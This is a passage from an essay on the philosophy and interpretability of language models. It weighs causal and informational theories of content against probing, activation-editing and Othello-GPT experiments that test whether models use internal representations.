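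The requirement of a causal link must also allow for common causes. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the example of a barometer, given by Dennis Stampe, who proposed an early causal theory of content in 1977. A fall in air pressure lowers the barometer's reading and also brings on a storm. The reading represents the storm, although neither causes the other. Without this allowance, no state could represent anything in the future. The solar eclipse of August 2045 has not caused any text, but the motions of the Earth and Moon that will produce it have also led astronomers to publish its date. A model trained on their tables could have states linked to the eclipse as the barometer's reading is linked to the storm.

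### Zebras and painted mules

If causal links are so common, a causal theory has to explain which of them determine content. Jerry Fodor's answer, the asymmetric dependence theory, was a response to the disjunction problem. Suppose that zebras cause a certain state in someone's mind, and that a cleverly painted mule sometimes causes it too. On Fodor's theory the state represents zebras if two conditions hold:

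- There is a lawful causal connection between zebras and the state.
- Whatever else causes the state does so only because zebras do, and the dependence does not run the other way.

Painted mules cause the state only because they look like zebras. If zebras didn't cause it, painted mules wouldn't either. But if people learned to spot painted mules, the mules would stop causing the state and zebras would still cause it. The mules' link to the state therefore depends on the zebras' link, but not the reverse, so the state means "zebra", and a person who enters it on seeing a painted mule has made a mistake.

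A model might compute a particular state whenever a text mentions zebras. With the weights fixed, the immediate cause of that state is the token "zebra" in the prompt. Typing the word would still produce the state if zebras stopped causing people to write it, but zebras could no longer produce the state through the word if typing the word stopped producing it. The link between zebras and the state therefore depends on the link between the word and the state, so by Fodor's test the state seems to represent the word.

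This argument may prove too much. A zebra affects a person's mind only through something like a striped image on the retina, so the same test might assign the retinal image as the content. A defender of the theory can reply that zebras reach the mind by many routes, including sight, sound and signs at the zoo, and that the connection would survive the loss of any one of them. The model has several routes too, such as "zebra", the French "zèbre" and "the striped animal related to the horse". Goldstein and Levinstein report research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the same core features were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, so a state like that doesn't represent one particular word. But all of the model's routes consist of text, so "text about zebras" remains a candidate for the state's content. A person's routes have much less in common, which makes it harder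 to find an alternative to "zebra" as the content.

Asymmetric dependence, as usually understood, favours the sceptic. Someone could object that the text's link does depend on the animal's, since these texts produce the same state only because zebras led people to write similar things in different languages. But Fodor's theory is usually read as being about how causal links depend on each other at one time, however they arose. A model could also learn a similar state from what people have written about unicorns in many languages, with no unicorns to cause it.

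### How much a prompt can carry

There is also a mathematical limit on what a model's activations can carry about a situation. Let S be the situation, T the prompt that describes it and h an activation. If the weights are fixed, and S can affect h only through T, then the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, gives

I(S; h) ≤ I(S; T) and I(S; h) ≤ I(T; h)

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and someone's daily message mentions an umbrella on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. If nothing else in the messages depends on the weather, each one carries about 0.28 bits of information about whether it is raining. No activation that a model computes from the message can carry more information than that about the day's weather, however large the model is.

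By the other inequality, an activation always carries at least as much information about the prompt as about the situation. If a state represented whatever it carried the most information about, an activation could never represent the situation in preference to the text. That rule is a bad one for both models and people, because it would also mean that nobody's visual states represent zebras in preference to retinal images. Light from a zebra has to pass through the eye, so a brain state that depends on sight alone carries at least as much information about the retinal image as about the zebra.

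The limit on I(S; h) applies only while the weights are fixed. The prompt "The capital of Poland is" carries no information about which city is the capital. But, as with Warsaw's latitude, we can compare models trained in worlds where the capital is different, and the activation at "is" would probably vary with the capital across those models. The limit in that comparison is I(S; h) ≤ I(S; T, D), where D is the training texts. For general facts about the world, the relevant limit is therefore the information in the whole body of text.

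Williams doubts that text carries enough information to connect a model to the things it describes. One suggestion is that a model's state correlates with the word "coconut", which correlates with the presence of coconuts near the speaker. Williams replies that people often talk about things that are absent, past, future, merely possible or fictional, and often say false things, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

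This is a strong objection to any theory that relies on the presence of the object. It would be just as strong against human thought, since people also think about coconuts when none are around. But a text can depend on the facts without depending on what is near the writer. People all over the world write that Warsaw lies on the Vistula because it does. Errors and fiction weaken this dependence. They rule out information in Dretske's sense, which requires certainty, but not in Scarantino's, which requires only a change in probability.

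Fiction remains a difficulty because texts agree that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street about as reliably as they agree that Napoleon died on Saint Helena, and a model could learn both in the same way. If its state for Napoleon is about a real person and its state for Holmes is not, the difference must lie partly in the history of the texts, because the model may contain nothing that marks it.

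### Borrowed reference

The words a model produces may refer to things even if its internal states do not. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that language models' words can refer. They drew on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker, such as the history of the word's use. A person who has picked up the name "Aristotle" but knows almost nothing about the man can still use it to ask who he was.

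Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, similarly argues that a model's output is meaningful simply because it depends on a language that already exists. An ant that happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand has not said anything about Nero, because its marks do not depend on a language in this way. On one version of the view, which comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, models can use names but cannot be producers in a naming practice, the people who deal directly with the named person or thing and whose use keeps the name attached to it.

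Borrowed reference implies little about a model's internal states. Grindrod, for example, thinks it implausible that the models have mental content of their own. A phone keyboard that suggests "Warsaw" after someone types "Wars" displays the name of a city, though it may contain nothing more than a list of common words. Coelho Mollo and Millière instead derive the meaning of a model's output from the content of its internal states. They point out that a photocopy inherits its meaning from whoever wrote the original, whereas models mostly produce sentences that nobody has written before. But the words and grammar of a new sentence are still borrowed, so a meaningful answer about Warsaw is weak evidence that any activation represents the city.

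### Images and robot actions

The premise that a model's states are linked only to text is false for models trained on images as well as text. A photo of a zebra depends on the animal's stripes whether or not the photographer knows what a zebra is, so part of the causal chain from the zebra to the model does not pass through anyone's beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that even if the sceptic is right about text-only models, that might matter little.

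Images do not solve the problem of distance, however, because a state that responds to photos of zebras might represent only patterns of pixels. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither images nor a robot body is necessary or sufficient for content about the world. Their example of an image model is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP could succeed by tracking which features of pictures go with which features of captions. Some other systems attach an image encoder to a trained language model, giving it new inputs but leaving its weights unchanged.

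Robots vary in the same way. In SayCan, a system from 2022, a language model breaks a request into simple steps and separate software moves the robot. Whether the movements succeed or fail never changes the language model's weights. In more recent systems, such as RT-2 and Gemini Robotics, developers train the model itself on camera images, instructions and robot actions that achieve particular goals. When such a robot picks up a cup, the cup affects the model's states through the camera, and those states affect the cup through the arm. A model limited to text affects cups only through people who act on what it writes.

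## Causal influence: whether the model uses the information

The use condition requires that the information a state carries influences what the system does. It concerns the part of the causal chain that runs from a model's activations to its output. The earlier part links a thing to the activations, and can run through a robot's camera or a writer's report.

Fodor adopts a condition of this kind because we attribute representations to people to explain their behaviour. Someone takes an umbrella because they believe it is raining. If the state we call that belief had no effect on anything they did or thought, it would explain nothing, and we would have no reason to call it a belief about rain. Similarly, a pattern of activations might carry perfect information about Polish geography, but if the model would produce the same output without it, the pattern doesn't help explain why the model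 answers "Warsaw".

A model uses the information an activation carries only if the information itself affects the output. In Dretske's example, a soprano sings a word and the sound shatters a glass, which would have shattered whatever the word meant. Similarly, almost any large change to an activation will alter a model's output, so an altered output is not enough to show that the model uses the information about one property. A researcher has to change that information and find that the output changes in a way that fits the property.

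### Information that the model ignores

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. Suppose a model processes a list of moves from the board game Othello, and its activations only preserve the list. The moves determine which discs are on which squares, so a powerful enough probe could learn to compute the board position from them, even if the model never did.

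A simpler probe reduces this risk but doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes on a model of Othello moves and found that the probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify which kind of rule an illegal move had broken. This information is easy to extract, but the model might not use it, and Cao and colleagues leave that question to future work.

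*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a thought experiment to illustrate the difference between containing information and using it. You are playing Othello, and something outside keeps calling out moves that are nearly always legal. You look outside and find a grid of two kinds of seeds that shows the exact state of your game. The calls may depend on the seeds, but the grid could also be just a record. To test this, you could swap one seed for the other kind and listen for different calls. Researchers run the equivalent test on a model by editing its activations.

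### Harding's criteria and interventions

Harding's framework specifies what an edit of this kind has to achieve. It divides the model in two at a chosen layer. The layers below form an encoder, which turns an input s into an activation h(s), and the layers above form a decoder, which turns the activation into an output:

output = Decoder(h(s)), where h(s) = Encoder(s)

The framework also requires a task, which is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. Harding then proposes three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property Z:

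- **Information:** the pattern carries information about Z.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for one of the activations to misrepresent Z.

A successful probe is evidence for the first criterion. The other two require interventions, which alter h(s) before the decoder processes it.

| Intervention | What it does to the activation | Expected effect on the task |
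|---|---|---|
| Ablate | Reduces the information about Z | Performance falls, if the model was using that information |
| Modify | Shifts the activation towards a chosen value of Z | The output changes to fit that value |
| Correct | Shifts the activation towards the true value of Z | Performance improves, if the activation was misrepresenting Z |

When BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", it gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If BERT uses the number of the subject, ablating that information should make the two forms about equally likely, and modifying it to plural should make "wave" more likely. Correcting the information is an intervention for cases where a model fails. For example, BERT may have classified "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would shift the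 activation towards "noun". If the diagnosis is right, BERT should then give "grammatical" a higher probability.

A researcher can't simply delete the information about number, because nothing in the decoder is labelled as the part that reads it. Harding's solution is to use probes as stand-ins for the decoder. An intervention a counts as an ablation only if it makes every successful and plausible probe g less certain, which means raising the entropy of the probe's prediction:

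H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

A probe's output has an entropy of about 0.08 bits when it gives "singular" a probability of 0.99, and 1 bit when it gives it 0.5. The condition covers every plausible probe because the decoder might read grammatical number differently from any one of them. If a researcher made only one probe fail and the model's output stayed the same, the model might still be using the information.

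The intervention must also leave other properties alone. For any other property Y, the predictions of its probes should be almost the same before and after:

D_KL(g_Y(h(s)) ‖ g_Y(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0

Here D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Without this control, the experiment on "waves" could mislead, because the edit might also have scrambled the information about which noun is the subject. BERT would then give "waves" and "wave" similar probabilities even if it had never used the information that the edit was meant to remove.

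Because no one can check every other property, Harding suggests checking those that appear in a plausible rival explanation, and comparing the edit with random edits of the same size. Two properties may be so closely correlated that no edit can change one without the other. Harding accepts that there may then be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

Finally, the output has to change as we would expect. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If ablating number moves both to 50%, that is evidence that the model uses number. If the ablation instead leads the model to give "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the prediction may be worse, but the verb still agrees with a singular subject, so the ablation has not shown that the model uses number. This requirement rules out cases like the soprano's, where a state's effect is unrelated to its content.

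The test for misrepresentation is less complete because it finds only the misrepresentations that do some harm. A model can give the right answer despite a false internal state, just as the driver with the bad map of Toronto can get to the right place by keeping to the highways. Correcting the state would not improve the answer, so the test would miss the error. However, a researcher trying to explain a failure will care about the misrepresentations that the test does find.

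### Erasing grammatical number

One way to approximate an ablation is iterative null-space projection. A researcher trains a linear probe for a property and then removes from each activation the component that the probe relies on. If the probe scores activations along a direction w of length 1, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (w·h)w

The probe's score is now w·h′ = 0 for every sentence, so the probe can no longer tell singular from plural. Other directions may still carry the information, so the researcher trains a new probe on the edited activations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds. The model then finishes its computation using the edited activations.

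In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri and colleagues (2022) tested whether BERT uses its linear code for grammatical number. They chose subject–verb agreement because a model can't solve it without the subject's number. Erasing the code made BERT worse at choosing the right verb form, as we would expect if BERT uses it. They also found that BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs.

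The method only approximates Harding's ablation. A non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property afterwards, and the projection may remove information about other properties. Elazar and colleagues partly addressed the second problem by also removing the same number of random directions, to measure how much damage erasure does in general. A specific loss of agreement is still good evidence that BERT uses grammatical number. But grammatical number is a property of words, so this evidence can't show that a model uses information about anything outside language.

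### A model trained on lists of moves

Othello-GPT is the best-known experiment on a state that a model's inputs never display. Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. It starts with four discs in the centre, and the players take turns placing black and white discs on the other 60 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and all the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game.

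Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each playable square. The training data did not include the rules, the board, the colours of the discs or the fact that C4 is next to B4. They trained the main model on 20 million games of random legal moves, and a second model on championship games between people.

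On new games, the first model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model. To find out whether the model had memorised its training games, the researchers trained another version without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on sequences that were not in its training data was still 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then looked for the board with probes, which classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, while probes that were small neural networks had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer. Neural network probes on an untrained model were wrong about 26% of the time, so the probes on the trained model were relying on something it had learned. But training might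 only have made the list of moves easier for the probes to read, so the result did not show whether the model or the probe had computed the board.

They therefore edited the activations. In each test they took a partial game and chose one square to change, for example from white to black. They then adjusted the activation x at the latest move in small steps,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where L is the probe's loss if the altered board is the right answer, and α sets the size of each step. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier moves. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and the new colour lasted only after further edits.

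Li and colleagues compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the model's top N predictions, counting as errors each illegal move the model included and each legal move it left out. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

They also tested 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could produce. The edits reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence against memorisation, because the model can't have learned which moves follow an impossible board. The later layers must be combining information about individual squares.

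In Harding's terms, each edit approximates a modify intervention. It provides more convincing evidence than a drop in performance would, because the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves should become legal or illegal. The score is also a partial test of whether the edit left the other squares alone, because disturbing them would often change the set of legal moves.

After an edit, the activations encode a board that differs from the actual game, and the model predicts moves that are illegal in that game, so misrepresentation is clearly possible in principle. To explain the model's own mistakes, a researcher would need to find games where it predicts an illegal move, look for a square that the activations encode wrongly, and test whether correcting it makes the prediction legal.

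### "Mine" and "yours"

Because linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the model encoded the board non-linearly. But the non-linear probes might have computed the board themselves, a possibility that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg removed most of this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) by relabelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate with these labels, compared with about 75% for black and white.

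The labels matter because a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, which is an exclusive-or of two facts that no weighted sum of the two can compute. A probe for black and white therefore needs an extra step that a probe for "mine" and "yours" doesn't. The original attempt failed because it tested for the wrong property. A researcher who had stopped there might have concluded that the model had no simple code for the board.

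The new labels also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for one square at every layer, instead of adjusting an activation step by step. Changing a disc's owner left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73. So the later layers respond to the directions that the probes had found. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a linear probe could recover the board even from a single-layer version of the model.

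If the model encodes discs as "mine" and "yours", its activations represent something closer to "this disc belongs to the player about to move" than to "this disc is black". The activations that encode a disc change on every turn, even when the disc stays the same.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner took the linear edits to show that the encoded board causally determines the model's outputs. "Influences" would be more accurate, because the model does not seem to rely only on the encoded board to make predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the model often arrived at the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board. A simpler cue may be enough as the board fills up, because any given empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move. Edits after move 30 still worked, leaving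 0.112 errors instead of 1.988, so the model still uses the encoded board at that stage, probably alongside other information.

The model is also less reliable late in the game. Cao and colleagues added up the probability it gives to every illegal move, not only its top prediction. The total rose as the game went on and reached 7.1% at move 58.

### Many local rules

The evidence so far suggests that the model uses a large collection of local rules to compute the board and to get from the board to legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron, identified in earlier work, whose rule covers only four squares in a row. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the code for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be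 wrong, and other parts of the model have to compensate.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict the neuron's activity. In layer 5, the trees explained at least 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as a diagonal line of the opponent's discs ending at a given square.

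They then tested whether the model uses these neurons. For each square, they switched off the neurons matching one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. With squares near the centre excluded, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the first group and 8% of the second. This difference would be expected if the model uses these neurons, but even in the first group the move usually kept more than a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues infer that the model has other mechanisms they have not found, and they mention work by Maar (2025) on circuits that track changes of ownership during a game.

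A model that relies on a collection of local rules can still meet the use condition for representing the board, because that condition requires only that information about the squares influences the predicted moves. Any program that finds legal moves in Othello has to look along many separate lines, and the model does this with a separate neuron for many of them. The local rules are evidence against the stronger claim that the model represents the rules of Othello in general, since the neuron for A4 to D4 doesn't help with the same pattern on another row.

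### Re-tests with other models and other rules

A result from one model of one game could be a fluke, so later researchers have tested other models and other games. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves. They concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board, and found that the models' board features were highly similar. This makes it unlikely that the features depend on the details of Li and colleagues' model. The similarity is evidence about how the features are structured, but it doesn't show whether each model uses them.

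Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, repeated the edits on models that had each learned two games at once. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour, so the same list of moves can produce a different board from the one in standard Othello. When they edited the NoMidFlip board using directions from a probe trained on the standard game, the edits worked almost as well as with a probe trained on NoMidFlip, so the models use a shared code for the board in both games.

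A small group of components in layers 4 and 5 influences which game's rules the model applies. Chawla and colleagues gave the model lists of moves that were legal in both games, then measured the probability it assigned to next moves that were legal in only one. Moves legal in standard Othello received 0.48 of that probability. Steering the components in one direction raised this share to 0.68, and steering them in the other direction lowered it to 0.01.

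Disabling the same components lowered the total probability of legal moves only slightly, from 0.999 to 0.964. But the probability of moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. An ablation can appear harmless on average even though the model uses the information, because the information matters for only a few inputs. Tests for use therefore need inputs where the property makes a difference.

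In another pairing, Chawla and colleagues renamed all the squares at random in the second game. The model's directions for the two versions looked unrelated, but a single rotation aligned them almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.98 compared with 0.68 for random directions. When the researchers applied such a rotation to the activations partway through a standard game, the model predicted the corresponding moves under the new names. The later layers evidently used a code for board positions that did not depend on which token named each square.

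The model learned to track a second board mainly where doing so improved its predictions. In a third variant, DelFlank, trapped discs are removed instead of changing colour. Hardly any DelFlank training games remain legal in standard Othello for more than about 12 moves, so tracking both boards was rarely useful. When Chawla and colleagues used move sequences legal in both games, probes recovered the standard board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%.

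### From Othello to ordinary text

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that a system trained to predict the next token can learn only correlations between tokens. It carries information about the state of the board, which its inputs do not display, and that information influences its output in a way that fits the rules of the game. It is less clear that the board is outside the text in the way that a city such as Warsaw is.

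A program generated the 20 million games, so there were no physical discs to causally affect the model. The board is a mathematical function of the list of moves, and any two lists that lead to the same board, with the same player to move, can continue in the same ways. A sceptic can therefore describe the model's code for the board as a summary of which tokens may come next, in which case its content would be about text.

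This sceptic has difficulty explaining the impossible boards. No list of moves leads to such a board, so an activation edited to encode one can't be a summary of any list, yet the model predicts the moves that would be legal on it. A description in terms of squares and their owners covers both these cases and the ordinary ones. This supports the view that the activations represent a board, though only an abstract one, like the board two people share when they play chess in their heads.

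Othello transcripts differ from ordinary text in two ways that make it harder to generalise from them. A list of moves determines the exact state of the board, whereas "Anna took the last train home" leaves open almost everything about Anna and the train. The transcripts also contain no mistakes, lies or fiction. Tracking what a transcript implies is therefore the same as tracking the true state of the game. A model trained on ordinary text could track what people write about Poland and still be wrong about the country.

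The random games also gave the model an unusually strong incentive to compute the board. Every legal move was equally likely, so nothing else about a game could improve the predictions. The model trained on championship games had a different incentive, since good players prefer some legal moves to others. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best non-linear probes misclassified 9.4% of squares. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and others found that a model trained on championship games may predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones makes most of the games it produces invalid.

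The two training sets differed in size as well as randomness. The championship model had about 112,000 training games, while the random-game model had 20 million. We therefore can't conclude that models learn to track the world only when the data are random. Ordinary text resembles the championship games in that people choose their words for many reasons, but it is closer to the random games in scale, and we can't tell from this comparison which resemblance matters more.

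Evidence from language is therefore more useful than further work on Othello. In a 2021 study, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas trained two language models further on artificial stories and instructions, and found that the models' activations carried at least some information about the situation the text described.

Suppose a chatbot says that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, and editing an activation changes its answer to "Kraków". This would show that the model uses the information the activation carries, but not whether that information is about the capital or about the most likely next word. To find out, a researcher would need to change one while holding the other fixed, as Harding's control condition requires. With Othello, researchers could use boards that no transcript describes. For the capital of Poland, the closest equivalent would be a case where the usual wording doesn't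 match the facts.

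## What can go wrong in experiments that alter internal states

If editing an activation changes a model's answer from "Warsaw" to "Kraków", then the edited activation can affect the answer. This doesn't show that the use condition is met, because that condition concerns what happens when nobody edits anything, and the edit may work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Experiments can also miss a state that the model does use, because deleting it may barely change the output.

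### Activations the model never produces

Most editing experiments assume that the model could have produced the edited activation on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this assumption fails in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and, for one kind of input, always lies in a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). If a researcher takes the activation (0, 1) and replaces its first number with the first number of another activation, (1, 0), the result is (1, 1). This point is about 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. Each number is normal on its own, but the model never produces the two together for this kind of input. Grant and colleagues prove that copying numbers in this way will eventually produce a point outside almost any shape the activations form, except a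 box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

In tests on language models, three common editing methods all produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural activations differ among themselves.

An unnatural activation can set off a computation that plays no part in ordinary runs but happens to produce the output the researcher predicted. It may also change the model's behaviour on inputs that the researcher never tests. Some unnatural activations are harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the edit adds to the activation h a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the rest of the computation is unaffected.

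The best remedy so far is to penalise unnatural activations while searching for the edit. When Grant and colleagues did this in a 7-billion-parameter model, the edited activations moved closer to natural ones and the edits worked as well as before. They describe the method as a first step. The method can't help when the experiment requires an unnatural state, as with the impossible boards in Othello-GPT. In that case, the precision of the result guards against a misleading conclusion, because an unrelated computation would be very unlikely to yield the right legal moves on 1,000 different boards.

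### Pathways that are normally dormant

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain in detail how an edit can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. They studied activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of an activation from a run on one text into a run on another. If something copied from "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes the model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris", it seems to carry the landmark's location. Researchers often copy only the component along one direction v of length 1. With h_A for the Eiffel Tower activation and h_B for the Colosseum activation, the edited activation is

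h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

The result is misleading if v mixes two unrelated directions. One of them, which Makelov and colleagues call disconnected, differs between the two texts, but no later layer responds to it. The other, the dormant direction, could change the answer but has the same value for both texts. Write each activation as a pair, with the disconnected value before the dormant one, and suppose that h_A = (1, 0) and h_B = (−1, 0). If v = (1, 1)/√2, then

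h_B′ = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The dormant value is now 1, although it was not 1 for either text, and this causes the later layers to produce "Paris". The researcher concludes that v carries the location, although nothing along v affected the answer in either original run.

Makelov and colleagues found this effect in real models. In one case, the model had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Peter found a mango. Peter gave it to" with "Anna". A search algorithm found a direction in one layer's small neural network that seemed to encode the order of the names, even though earlier work had found that this network contributed almost nothing to the task. The other case was changing a fact by editing a model's weights, which can succeed by activating a dormant pathway. This would explain why other researchers had been able to change facts by editing layers that didn't seem to store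 them.

Wu and colleagues disputed the argument in a 2024 reply. Makelov and colleagues themselves consider one possible defence, that the layer contains two directions which both carry the information but whose effects normally cancel out. The edit would then expose a code that was already there. They find this implausible because almost every such layer between two components that exchange information would need a cancelling pair. Even if the defence is right, the use condition is still not met, because a pair of directions that always cancel has no effect on the output.

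The problem does not discredit patching in general. In the task with the names, Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that does carry the order of the names, in the main list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. They confirmed its role with experiments on the mechanism as well as on the final output. A simple check is to remove the part of v that no later layer responds to and repeat the edit. In the Eiffel Tower example, this would leave only the dormant direction, which has the same value for both texts, so the edit would have no effect.

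### Finding any algorithm in any network

To show that a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers usually use a framework called causal abstraction. They propose an algorithm with named intermediate values and a map from the network's activations to those values. For the sentence about the mango, the algorithm might record whether the giver is the person named first or second, then output the other name. The researchers use the map to swap in the value from another sentence, and check whether the network's output changes as it would in the algorithm. The proportion of successful swaps is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

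Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is trivial if the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes. Given a network that performs a task, a map exists that matches it perfectly to any algorithm for the same task. The proof assumes that each layer's activation identifies the input, that some activation at each layer leads to each possible output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps. Since the activation identifies the input, the map can work out the algorithm's intermediate value itself, whether or not the network ever computed it. And since some activation leads to every output, the map can turn a swapped value into an activation that gives the required answer. (Claims that a network's structure matches the world's face a similar threat of triviality.)

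The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues used the task with the names to study Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million models had learned the task. But with a flexible non-linear map, the accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy during training rose roughly in step with the model's. But this restriction assumes that models encode information linearly, which may be what the experiment is meant to test, and there is good evidence that models encode some features non-linearly.

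Testing the map on new cases is better. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, the accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data and apply it to unfamiliar names. A map is much harder to dismiss if it passes this test and no such map can be found for a model with random weights. Researchers can run the test without assuming a linear code.

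### Components that take over

Deleting a state can make it look less important than it is. Suppose one component normally adds 3 points to a model's score for "Warsaw". A later component adds nothing while the first is working, but adds 2.5 points when the first is missing. Deleting the first component then lowers the score by only 0.5 points. McGrath and colleagues found this kind of backup behaviour in large language models in 2023, and Makelov and colleagues mention it as a source of false negatives.

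A researcher can avoid this problem by holding the later component at its normal output during the deletion. In the example, the score would then fall by the full 3 points. But the model may then be in a state that never occurs naturally, because one component is missing while the later ones behave as if it were present. The result therefore needs the same checks as any other unnatural edit.

Backup components also mean that a model can use a state even if its output would be the same without it. Suppose two people throw stones at a bottle, and one stone smashes it a moment before the other arrives. The first stone broke the bottle, even though the second would have broken it anyway. In the same way, a state can produce the answer "Warsaw" even if a backup would have produced that answer in its absence. So the use condition should require that the information actually influences the output,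 which is still possible when deleting the state leaves the output unchanged.

### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

All of these experiments start with a property that the researcher has chosen. If the model organises its information differently, they may miss it, as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT did by looking for black and white discs. Sparse autoencoders instead search for the features that a model's activations are made of. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to approximate each activation h as a sum of fixed directions:

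h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

The autoencoder may have far more directions than the activation has numbers, but training penalises it for using many at once, so most of the amounts aᵢ are zero for any given text. The method is based on the superposition hypothesis, according to which models have more features than dimensions, so each neuron takes part in many unrelated features.

A person or another model then labels each direction by looking for what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common, such as mentions of Texas. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so the directions may not be understandable. A label may also describe something that merely correlates with what the direction does.

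Using the reconstructions can also make a model much worse at predicting text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the best reconstructions of the time usually made a model predict text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

It may be possible to do without this second network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can understand most neurons directly. In the last layer of a well-known image model, the share of neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100% after ordinary improvements to the model's design. For language models, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports a finding by Cammarata's company, Goodfire, that removing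 the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could study the model itself without worrying whether a substitute matches it.

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to one another and to a model's output on a single prompt. To make these graphs, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 that imitates the original but consists of more readable features. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and activated a "California" feature instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

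The graph describes the replacement model, but the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model. As Šekrst and Geld note, this makes the test partly independent of the replacement model, because a misleading graph would tend to predict effects that don't occur. The edits still have the problem of unnatural activations. According to Grant and colleagues, some of the 2025 experiments multiplied the values of features by as much as 15. Each graph also took researchers a lot of work and explains only one prompt.

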